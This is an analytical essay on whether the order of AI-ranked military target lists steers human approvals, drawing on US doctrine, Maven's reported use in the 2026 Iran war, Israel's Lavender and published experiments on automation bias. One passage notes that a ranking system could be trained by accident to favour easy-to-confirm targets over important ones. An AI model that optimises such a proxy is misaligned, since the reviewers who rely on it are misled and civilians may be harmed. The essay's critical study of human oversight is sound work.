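# Position Bias in Ranked Lists and Machine-Prioritized Target Queues

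## How target lists are ranked and why top items get approved

People who choose from a ranked list pick items near the top more often than quality alone explains, because an item's position itself affects its chance of being selected. Researchers call this effect position bias. They have measured it in search engines, in recommender systems (software that suggests films or products) and in elections, where a candidate can gain votes by being listed first on the ballot.

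Armed forces now use software that sifts intelligence on an enemy, compiles long lists of possible targets and can rank them by priority. A human then approves or rejects them. If most approved targets were at the top of the list, the software may have put the best targets first, the reviewers may have been more lenient with whatever came first, or they may have run out of time before reaching the rest. A log that records only approvals can look the same in all three cases, although the human check works in the first, fails in the second and never reaches much of the list in the third.

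### From nomination to approval

The United States publishes its doctrine for choosing targets, so readers can see where ranking enters the process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the 2018 manual for operations that combine several services, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and might be acted against by a commander. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organization or something virtual.

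A possible target starts as a nomination, an entity that someone has put forward for human review. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and record what they know about its function, the larger system it belongs to (such as air defense or fuel supply), and its possible vulnerabilities. When the folder meets a set standard, the entity moves to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet it by checking that it is what the analysts think it is. Vetting is optional, but the Joint Chiefs want it for targets that run a high risk of mistaken identity or may also have a civilian use. They argue that vetting every target would overload the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases.

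A board or similar body then validates each vetted candidate by checking it against the commander's objectives and guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may use its weapons. Candidates that pass go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack them. Hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries outside the war belong on a separate no-strike list.

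The formal ranking of individual targets happens only after this. The air, land and naval commands under a joint commander each pick the validated targets they want struck in a coming period. Staff merge the picks into one draft, rank them and send the draft to the commander. The result is the joint integrated prioritized target list, which doctrine says the joint force commander approves and maintains. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a team in the air operations center ranks the targets if the commander has delegated the job, and the commander may approve all or part of the list. Planners can also draw a cut line on the draft where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out, before orders go to the units.

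Under doctrine, the validation board rules on individual candidates and the commander rules on a list. For position bias, the relevant kind of approval is a human decision, made one nomination at a time, that the nomination may go forward. On paper, that resembles the board's work more than the commander's. Doctrine also makes an exception to the usual order for urgent cases, called dynamic targeting, which lets forces attack targets that turn up too late for the plan. The same standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that analysts may know such a target in less detail when the decision is made.

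### Validity and value

A target's merit has two parts. Validity is whether it is a lawful military target, and value is how much striking it matters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the two separate. They judge how critical a target is by four measures, none of which is a legal test: its value, which covers its importance to the enemy's system and to the attacker's own mission; how soon the enemy would feel the loss; how fast the enemy could recover from it; and how much the target produces.

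Ranking targets by value therefore doesn't show whether the top one is lawful. This does little harm if a board has already removed every unlawful target, as doctrine intends. It can do more harm if software ranks the candidates before people check them, because reviewers must then judge whether each target is lawful while working down a list ordered by value. A high rank is no reason to relax the legal check, though it might easily feel like one.

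The worst known error of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows that a target can look valuable without being valid. On February 28, the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the neighboring military base and had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. A building inside a base may well look valuable in a database, and ranking it by value would not have revealed that the base had given it up. US officials blamed human error and thought new technology an unlikely cause, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Neither account gives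 the school's place in any ranking, so the strike illustrates a failure of validity but is not evidence of position bias.

### What the software ranks

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or recommends information for a human who formally decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a program that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) groups the Maven Smart System with Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

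The clearest public description of how Maven ranks things concerns weapons, not targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks assets for a given strike. After the user picks a target that the software has detected, Maven shows which aircraft or other forces could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

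Whether AI ranks the targets themselves is less certain. In March 2026 a US defense official told MIT Technology Review that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, might rank lists of targets, which humans would then vet. The official was describing a possible use and did not confirm an existing one. Klare makes a stronger claim, that commanders can use Maven together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* relays a Washington Post report in which three unnamed people familiar with Maven said it had helped prioritize targets in Iran.

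Defense One gives a different account of Claude's part, describing it as an interface that helps Maven's other components work together and does not directly recommend targets. Both accounts could be right if another component does the ranking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such a system can pass on the priority of threats to an officer who directs a corps's artillery and missiles, but they offer this as an illustration of the type, not a description of what Maven does now. On this evidence, machine ranking of targets is plausible and perhaps already in use, but unconfirmed.

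The scale of Maven's use is better documented. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September of the same year.

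US commands keep databases of targets in peacetime, so much of the checking for the first day's 1,000 strikes could have happened weeks or years earlier. The average of under a minute and a half per strike therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. Minab suggests that relying on earlier checks can also be dangerous, since old checks go out of date. The figures do show how much a small staff can now process. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps headquarters used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. CSIS holds that the speed does not reduce rigor or judgment, but its evidence concerns output and headcount and includes little about how many errors the smaller staff catches.

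### Priority rank and display position

A target's priority rank is its place in the order the machine computes, and its display position is where the reviewer sees it. The two can differ. The product sheet for Palantir's Target Workbench describes a board whose columns follow the stages of targeting, on which users can sort and group targets flexibly. An officer who sorted the board by district might find the target the machine ranked first in the middle. Maven can also mark possible targets with yellow boxes on live drone or satellite video, which doesn't show them in a list.

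A priority rank can influence a reviewer only if it is visible on the screen, whether as a position, a number or a color. A log that stores the computed rank but not the screen is therefore incomplete evidence, because it leaves out what the reviewer saw.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a target's priority is different from its place in the order of attack, because forces sometimes have to hit one target to open the way to another. For example, they might strike a minor radar first to reach the airfield behind it. Strike times are therefore a poor substitute for ranks in any study of approvals.

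### Three routes from rank to approval

A nomination goes forward only if someone reviews it and then says yes. That gives a simple product:

P(approved at rank r) = P(reviewed at r) × P(approved, given reviewed, rank and merit)

Here P is probability and r is the place on the list, with 1 at the top. This assumes, for simplicity, that the screen shows the list in the machine's order. The second factor varies with merit, so the approval rate for a whole stretch of the list is an average over the nominations that people reviewed there. Researchers on web search use much the same product in their click models. The product also assumes that nobody approves a nomination unseen. If reviewers sometimes approve a whole page without opening the items, those approvals need a separate term.

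Rank and approval can become linked in three ways.

The first reason top items get approved more often is merit. If the software ranks well, nominations near the top deserve approval more often, so a careful reviewer will approve more of them even if they ignore rank.

Displaying nominations in ranked order affects how reviewers judge them and which ones they open. If two nominations of equal merit are both reviewed, and the higher one is approved more often because of its position, then display has changed the second factor, the chance of approval after review. One cause is trust bias, which means judging an item more favorably because a system ranked it high. Display can also lower the first factor, the chance of review, if reviewers lose interest further down the list and skip items they had time to open.

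Review capacity is an external limit on the number of items that the available reviewers can examine in the time they have. When it is smaller than the list and reviewers start from the top, the probability that an item is examined falls to zero at some point. Nominations below that point miss out because of their position, before anyone judges them. Changing the screen layout would only change which nominations miss out, whereas adding reviewers or time would reduce how many do.

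An invented example shows how hard these can be to tell apart. A machine ranks 100 nominations, and reviewers approve 40 from ranks 1 to 50 and 8 from ranks 51 to 100, so five in every six approvals come from the top half. Each row of the table produces this result.

| Route | Deserve approval (top half, bottom half) | Reviewed (top, bottom) | Approved (top, bottom) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
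| Merit | 40, 8 | 50, 50 | 40, 8 | Nothing |
| Display | 24, 24 | 50, 50 | 40, 8 | 16 wrong approvals at the top, 16 wrong rejections below |
| Capacity | 40, 40 | 50, 10 | 40, 8 | 32 deserving nominations never reviewed |

In the merit row, the reviewers make no mistakes, and the pattern comes entirely from a good ranking. In the display row, the ranking is worthless because both halves hold the same number of deserving nominations, and the reviewers create the pattern by approving 16 nominations at the top that they should have rejected. Striking those 16 wastes munitions if they lacked value and is unlawful if they lacked validity. In the capacity row, the ranking is equally worthless, but every decision is correct. Reviewers approve 80 percent of what they see in either half but see only a fifth of the bottom half, so they approve 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of it, or 8 out of 50.

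A record of which nominations people opened would identify the capacity case, because it would show 60 reviews instead of 100. It would not distinguish merit from display. For that, someone has to judge the same nominations again without knowing their rank, or change the order and see whether the approvals change with it. Real queues probably mix all three causes, which makes them harder to separate.

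Public argument about these systems mostly concerns whether a human makes the final decision. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans always will (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguished AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike from AI that controls it. Critics mostly accept that a human decides but doubt that this proves much. A human presses the approval button 48 times in each of the table's three rows, but "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

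There are three views on how a target's rank in a list relates to its approval. One is that the order will steer approvals, because people with little time tend to trust and favor whatever the system puts first. Another is that individual review prevents this, because trained officers decide on each target separately, using criteria unrelated to its rank. The third is that approvals should cluster at the top, because a priority list is meant to put the most deserving targets there.

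## The view that rank order will steer approvals

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the international law scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that decision-support systems need more scrutiny. These systems have drawn less scrutiny than weapons that select and attack targets on their own, because a human formally decides. Dorsey and Bo argue that armies increasingly use such software to identify, select and nominate targets, and that it could "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement" in decisions that carry legal weight. Their main case is Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza since October 7, 2023.

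Theirs is a claim about decision-support software in general, and getting from it to a claim about rank order takes several more steps.

### From order to approval

The view's first premise is that the software determines what people see first. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine analysts who ask a system to find and prioritize targets in their area. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked target list, showing a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a priority target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks again, using only the forces already on station. The new option has a larger blast radius, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh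 the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

Nothing goes wrong in this scenario, and people make every choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it." By the time the lawyer is involved, the discussion is about how to strike this target, and no one has much reason to ask whether the entry in 40th place deserved a look first.

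The next step in the argument is that reviewers have little time for each target. In their earlier essay *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, Bo and Dorsey (2024) cite press reports that the Israeli military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel, its system for marking buildings, can produce more than 100 a day. An Israeli official quoted in the essay complained of having no time to look deeply into a target and of being "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." A reviewer who had to check 100 nominations in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each. Bo and Dorsey see hurried review as a legal problem too, because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

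Scarce time doesn't by itself favor the top of the list, though. Reviewers who start fresh and read the first folders closely might find more faults in them than in the ones they skim an hour later, and reject more of them. For approvals to follow the order, reviewers also have to believe that the order is informative.

This argument relies on automation bias, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) defines as a tendency to over-rely on automation. It can lead people to act on bad guidance or to miss something because the machine raised no alert. In a ranked queue, that would mean approving a weak nomination because it ranked high, or neglecting a strong one because it ranked low. Bo and Dorsey argue that people defer to machines more when they are stressed, short of time and facing a complex problem. Those conditions fairly describe a targeting cell in wartime. According to Klare, Nilza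 Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House worried that people involved in American targeting in Iran might rely too much on the system and fail to double-check it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect over-trust to be worse when a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation. A priority rank can combine a guess about what a target is, a judgment about how much it matters and an estimate of how soon it will move, while the reviewer sees only the rank.

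Trusting the order need not be lazy. Suppose a reviewer believes that 90 percent of nominations near the top are valid and 60 percent of those near the bottom. The reviewer opens one folder from each end and finds the same troubling detail in both, of a kind that turns up twice as often with invalid targets as with valid ones. By Bayes' rule, the detail halves the odds that each target is valid:

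Top: 9 to 1 becomes 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent

Bottom: 1.5 to 1 becomes 0.75 to 1, or about 43 percent

A reviewer who approves anything above 75 percent will approve the first and reject the second, although the folders are equally good. (The figures are invented, and a real reviewer might demand far more than 75 percent.)

Whether this is a mistake depends on where the rank came from. If the software computed it from the intelligence in the folder, the reviewer has counted that intelligence twice. If the list is ordered by value rather than validity, the reviewer's starting figures have no basis. But if the software drew on good evidence of validity that the folder leaves out, some deference is reasonable, and the two nominations were not equally strong.

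The last step is that rejecting a target is harder than approving it. Bo and Dorsey quote Klonowska, who writes that the speed and volume of recommendations create a climate in which they "are not to be ignored." They also point to action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. The design of the screen can add to this. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, discusses the problem in *The Triage Trap* (2026), an essay for the defense website War on the Rocks. Talbert warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default.

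However, these pressures would raise approvals everywhere on the list. A reviewer who finds it awkward to reject number 3 may find it just as awkward to reject number 80. Trust in the order is the only step that clearly gives the higher nomination an advantage once a reviewer has opened both, so the view depends heavily on it.

### When the alternatives never appear

Talbert argues that software can remove options entirely, which is more drastic than ranking them low. "What the model elevates becomes the decision," he writes, and what it filters out disappears. He imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left and a screen on which the software has highlighted a single building. The commander can only approve or refuse that target, rather than choose among several.

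He distinguishes this from the older problem of automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give them too little weight. His example of automation bias is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of Patriot air-defense missiles trusted the system's automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

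Talbert therefore supports the steering view less directly than his best line suggests. His main claim concerns nominations missing from the list, while position bias concerns the ones on it. The two problems overlap at the bottom of a long queue. An entry in 400th place is formally available, but if nobody scrolls that far, the effect is the same as if it had been filtered out. Talbert allows for this when he writes that under time pressure some alternatives may be present only nominally.

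One of Talbert's anecdotes comes closer to ranking. In a training exercise, he played on the enemy side, which used an AI system to monitor a hotel's surveillance cameras for a member of the other team. The man left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software moved that camera's feed below feeds with more confident matches. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage by hand, after another sensor suggested that he had left the building. Talbert offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim it proves the pattern.

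The exercise also shows why steering would matter more if the ranking were poor. Reviewers who follow a good order mostly approve good targets. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers could accidentally train a system to favor targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter. Reviewers would find such a list particularly hard to correct, because the top entries would pass inspection easily and still be the wrong ones to strike. An enemy could also exploit the order. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces.

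### Lavender

Bo and Dorsey, and also Talbert, discuss Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza for killing. The account comes from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The Israeli military disputes their account and says that its tools only assist analysts, who must examine each target independently.

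According to the officers, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's targets and found that it had correctly identified 90 percent as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each person, dozens of times a day. Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, he checked that the target was a man,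 which he could tell from a voice. An estimate of civilian deaths came separately. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said, except as a stamp of approval.

At B.'s pace, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. The short check also could not detect that a militant had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, which B. thought was the most common error.

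Other reporting supports the general account of a high volume of targets. A Washington Post article carried by the NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems, reports the argument that automation made it easier to generate many targets quickly, including low-level militants. The article doesn't confirm the 20-second figure, which remains one officer's description of his own work.

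Even if the officers' account is entirely accurate, it is weak evidence that order steers approval, because the score mattered mainly for whether it passed a threshold. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes, the head of an Israeli military AI center said, apparently about a system of this kind, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, also says that the military probably had a threshold for deciding whether a strike was warranted. Only people who scored above the threshold became potential targets. The score therefore had a very large effect, but that effect came from where the army set the threshold and would have been the same if every reviewer had ignored the ranking.

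Once a man's score passed the threshold, how high it was may hardly have mattered. An officer who checks only whether the target is male will approve a man who barely crossed the threshold as readily as one with the highest score in Gaza. The officers also describe loading hundreds of names into a tracking program and waiting to see who came home, so the order of the strikes depended on people's movements. They don't describe working down a list from the top.

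One detail even suggests the opposite. An officer who defended the system told Abraham that verification was worth an analyst's time only if the target was a senior commander. Senior commanders would be near the top of a list ranked by value. If reviewers check the most important targets most closely, they are most likely to reject a weak nomination when it is near the top.

Lavender therefore looks more like a case of rubber-stamping than of position bias, and approval rates by rank would help distinguish the two. A reviewer who approves 95 percent of nominations at every rank relies on the machine almost completely, but the order makes no difference. If a reviewer instead approves 90 percent at the top and 50 percent at the bottom, when the nominations at both ends are equally strong, the order is influencing the decisions even though the reviewer relies on the machine less. No published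 data compare approval rates by rank for Lavender or any other military system, so nobody outside these armies can tell which kind of reviewer is more common.

If the officers are right, the case supports the account of the conditions. They had too many names, superiors who shouted for more, and a successful test that led them to trust the software. They don't report having had a screen that ranked the names, though it is easy to believe that people working like that would favor whatever such a screen put first.

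Unlike its two rivals, the steering view predicts that display order will affect approval even when two nominations have equal merit and the list is short enough for reviewers to finish. If that view is right, reviewers will approve the nomination displayed higher more often, and swapping the two will move the advantage to the other. If individual review works as its defenders expect, the swap will change nothing. Under the third view, it should also change nothing, because the merit is the same.

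## The view that individual review by trained officers prevents it

Armed forces that use decision-support systems answer that the software only proposes targets, and that trained people then examine each one separately under binding rules that do not depend on its place in a queue.

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), makes this case in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. Under its standing procedure, which binds all its intelligence officers, only a trained and authorized human analyst may identify a target, and an authorized intelligence officer must then approve the identification. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and a person qualifies if they belong to an organized armed group or take a direct part in the fighting. An operational commander, who also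 hears from other specialists, decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, and commanders may not approve strikes by category.

According to the IDF, the Gospel suggests buildings and other objects that an analyst might look into, and the analyst has to examine the basis for each suggestion independently. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. This contradicts the officers who described approving Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* also considers the early reports of seconds-long checks probably wrong. Critics reply that a review procedure can be a facade. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*,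 argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions.

American commanders say much the same as the IDF, in less detail. Adm. Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decision. *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that he reminded subordinate commanders in a June memo that the force's legitimacy comes from its commitment to the law of armed conflict. Retired Gen. Joseph Votel, who held Cooper's post from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left intelligence unused because it had too few analysts to process it, and he sees AI as giving reviewers more information.

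Tal Mimran, an outside expert in military technology and law, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in Israeli deliberations after a system located a target. A team of experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military reward and the legality of the attack, and commanders could disregard the system's recommendation.

These accounts establish what officers are supposed to do, and Mimran's suggests that some do it. The IDF gives no figures for how long the checks take or how many suggestions analysts reject, though these figures would show more about how the rules work in practice.

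### What separate review can and cannot fix

The first section multiplied two factors, the chance that a nomination is reviewed and the chance that it is approved after review. The IDF's rules govern the second. If every officer applied them perfectly, two nominations of equal merit would have the same chance of approval after review.

The rules have much less to do with the first factor, because they govern how an analyst examines a suggestion but not which one the analyst opens first. The IDF says its tools are meant to focus analysts on information that is likely to matter. An army could therefore follow its procedures fully and still approve mostly the suggestions its software listed first, because its analysts never reached the rest.

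Several layers of review should help with the second factor, though they don't automatically cancel a bias that the reviewers share. Suppose that an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each pass a weak nomination 30 percent of the time when it is near the bottom of the list and 50 percent of the time when it is near the top. If they judge independently, its chances of passing all three are:

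Bottom: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent

Top: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

The layers stop most weak nominations at both ends of the list. But a weak nomination at the top is 4.6 times as likely to get through as one at the bottom, compared with 1.7 times under a single reviewer. If the analyst sees the order and the other two reviewers don't, the top nomination's chance of approval falls to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.5 percent, and the ratio stays at 1.7. These percentages are invented, and real reviewers are less independent than in this example. A commander who knows that two officers have already approved a target may examine it less closely.

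Individual review can therefore prevent position bias only if officers form their own judgment after a machine has already given them one, rather than just signing off. Several experiments suggest that military people often do form their own judgment.

### Distrust of algorithms

Algorithm aversion, the counterpart of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment. It can persist even when people have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are, and it leads them to reject correct advice.

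That error can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

The largest experimental study of distrust in targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion," especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary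 Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, but that more detailed information eliminated the gap.

Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal scholars assume it so often that it may become conventional wisdom. His complaint is fair, and the study's 2,015 military personnel are a much better sample than the students who usually take part in psychology experiments. He also calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

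The comparison measures trust in the machine only relative to trust in human officers. Suppose that participants approved 80 percent of strikes backed by human officers and 70 percent of those backed by the machine, when only half deserved approval. They would have trusted the machine less than people but still too much. Lower approval for the machine shows that participants gave it no special deference, which is what claims of automation bias are usually about, but it doesn't show that they scrutinized its recommendations enough.

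According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, and if so, the participants who came to trust the system had better reasons to. But armies are likely to want systems that show their sources, and the distrust that protects against a bad recommendation seems weakest with those systems. Similarly, if officers are most suspicious of the machine when many civilians might die, any influence of rank is more likely to show up in the nominations that look routine.

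### Cadets and trainee officers

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, measures reliance more directly, because every question had a right answer. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

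In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice about half as often as the public did, in 3.9 percent of rounds (20 of 516) against 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

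Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The public's score is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Still, the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

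The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, 44.4 percent of the time for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. This figure is probably misleading as evidence of distrust. The study describes it as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but it seems to cover every easy round with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and 44 percent of all rounds carried AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. A cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed had nothing to change but would count as having rejected correct advice. The figure for following wrong advice doesn't have this problem, since nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

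Another of the study's results gives less support to individual review. The cadets switched about as often on advice from an AI (6.5 percent of the time) as on advice from a human (6.1 percent). But they switched 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The study describes this as well-calibrated trust. That behavior is sensible, but it also means that trained people respond to signals of confidence, and they could easily take a place at the top of a priority list as one.

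In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a simulated reconnaissance mission (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the stranger who appeared in each one. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had on-screen labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and the trainees knew the labels could be wrong. A decision counted as correct if it followed the law of war and the rules of engagement, which required positive identification of hostile intent.

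Whether the labels were correct, incorrect or absent made no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves, perhaps because they had been warned that the labels might be wrong. But with so few participants, the estimates are imprecise, and the study could easily have missed a 50% increase in the odds of a correct decision due to the labels.

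The trainees also often misjudged what they saw. If the statistical model is an ordinary logit, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, its estimates imply that in the sharper clips of one series they decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he had a camera. Most of them therefore shot a man with a camera, and correct labels did not noticeably help. Individual review has to be accurate as well as independent, and this experiment provides evidence only of independence.

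Hood (2023) found a similar reluctance in a controlled study of people working with AI agents. Participants who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, but experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations were easier to explain.

### Trust in a source and the effect of order

None of this evidence comes from a ranked list. The West Point cadets saw one aircraft at a time, in random order, and the Australian trainees saw one clip at a time. The published accounts of *Black Box Warfare* describe comparisons by source, expected civilian harm and amount of detail, and they don't mention ranking. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the same project and gives its key question as whether decision-makers defer more to AI-generated intelligence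 or to human assessments. These studies test trust in a source, whereas position bias concerns how officers treat two nominations from the same source when one is displayed above the other.

The results still bear on the steering view, which depends heavily on reviewers trusting the order. The reviewer from the previous section believed that 90 percent of nominations near the top were valid and 60 percent of those near the bottom. Distrust of the software could change those beliefs in different ways. If the reviewer thought the ranking was meaningless, they would expect the same share of valid targets at both ends, perhaps 75 percent, and rank would stop mattering. If they thought the software was generally too optimistic, they might lower the figures to 80 and 50, which would make them more skeptical of every nomination but still leave them favoring the top of the list.

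An experiment that compares machine advice with human advice can't distinguish between these two reviewers, or detect order effects that don't depend on trust in the software. An officer who thinks little of the software may still start at the top of the list because it appears first on the screen, and be tired by the time he reaches the bottom.

The experiments make it hard to believe that trained people accept whatever a machine tells them, which is one version of the steering view. But the experiments don't rule out a smaller effect of rank, which could still matter a great deal across thousands of nominations.

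### From the experiment to the war

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and the West Point cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade. Real stakes might make officers more careful, and the extra distrust at high collateral damage in the Israeli study is some evidence for this. But people may also be more careful than usual when they know researchers are watching, as a commenter on Schneier's blog suggested about the same study.

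It is also unclear whether accountability reduces position bias or increases it. An officer who must answer for a wrongful strike has a strong reason to check the folder. But Dobos and colleagues describe moral buffering, in which people protect themselves from guilt by sharing responsibility with a machine or with the superiors who authorized its use. After a mistake, an officer may find it easier to defend having approved the first target on the list than the 80th.

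Time pressure more clearly harms individual review. The cadets had only seconds, but their task was simple and didn't involve weighing the presence of a family in a building. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper has said that AI tools can cut work that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. That frees time for judgment only if commanders don't use it to process more targets. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the IDF acknowledges more mistakes can happen when people have less time to take in the whole battlefield, as in the chaotic rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024. It also says that those involved still used considerable discretion that day, and that the air force has sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

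The volume of decisions may matter most. The cadets made ten decisions and the Australian trainees twelve. Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed, that US forces used AI to help strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. An officer who works at that scale learns how often the software is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Advice that is wrong half the time, as it was at West Point, keeps people alert in a way that a system that has been right 200 times in a row probably doesn't.

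Shereshevsky, whose experiment is the best evidence for the view, is more worried about volume than about deference. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they couldn't attack everything. In his example, an AI system produces 50 legitimate targets in a day. Even if officers review each one correctly, the result could be far more destruction than before. Individual review can confirm that all 50 targets are lawful, but a commander with enough weapons for only 20 can't use it to choose among them.

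## The view that a priority list should concentrate approvals

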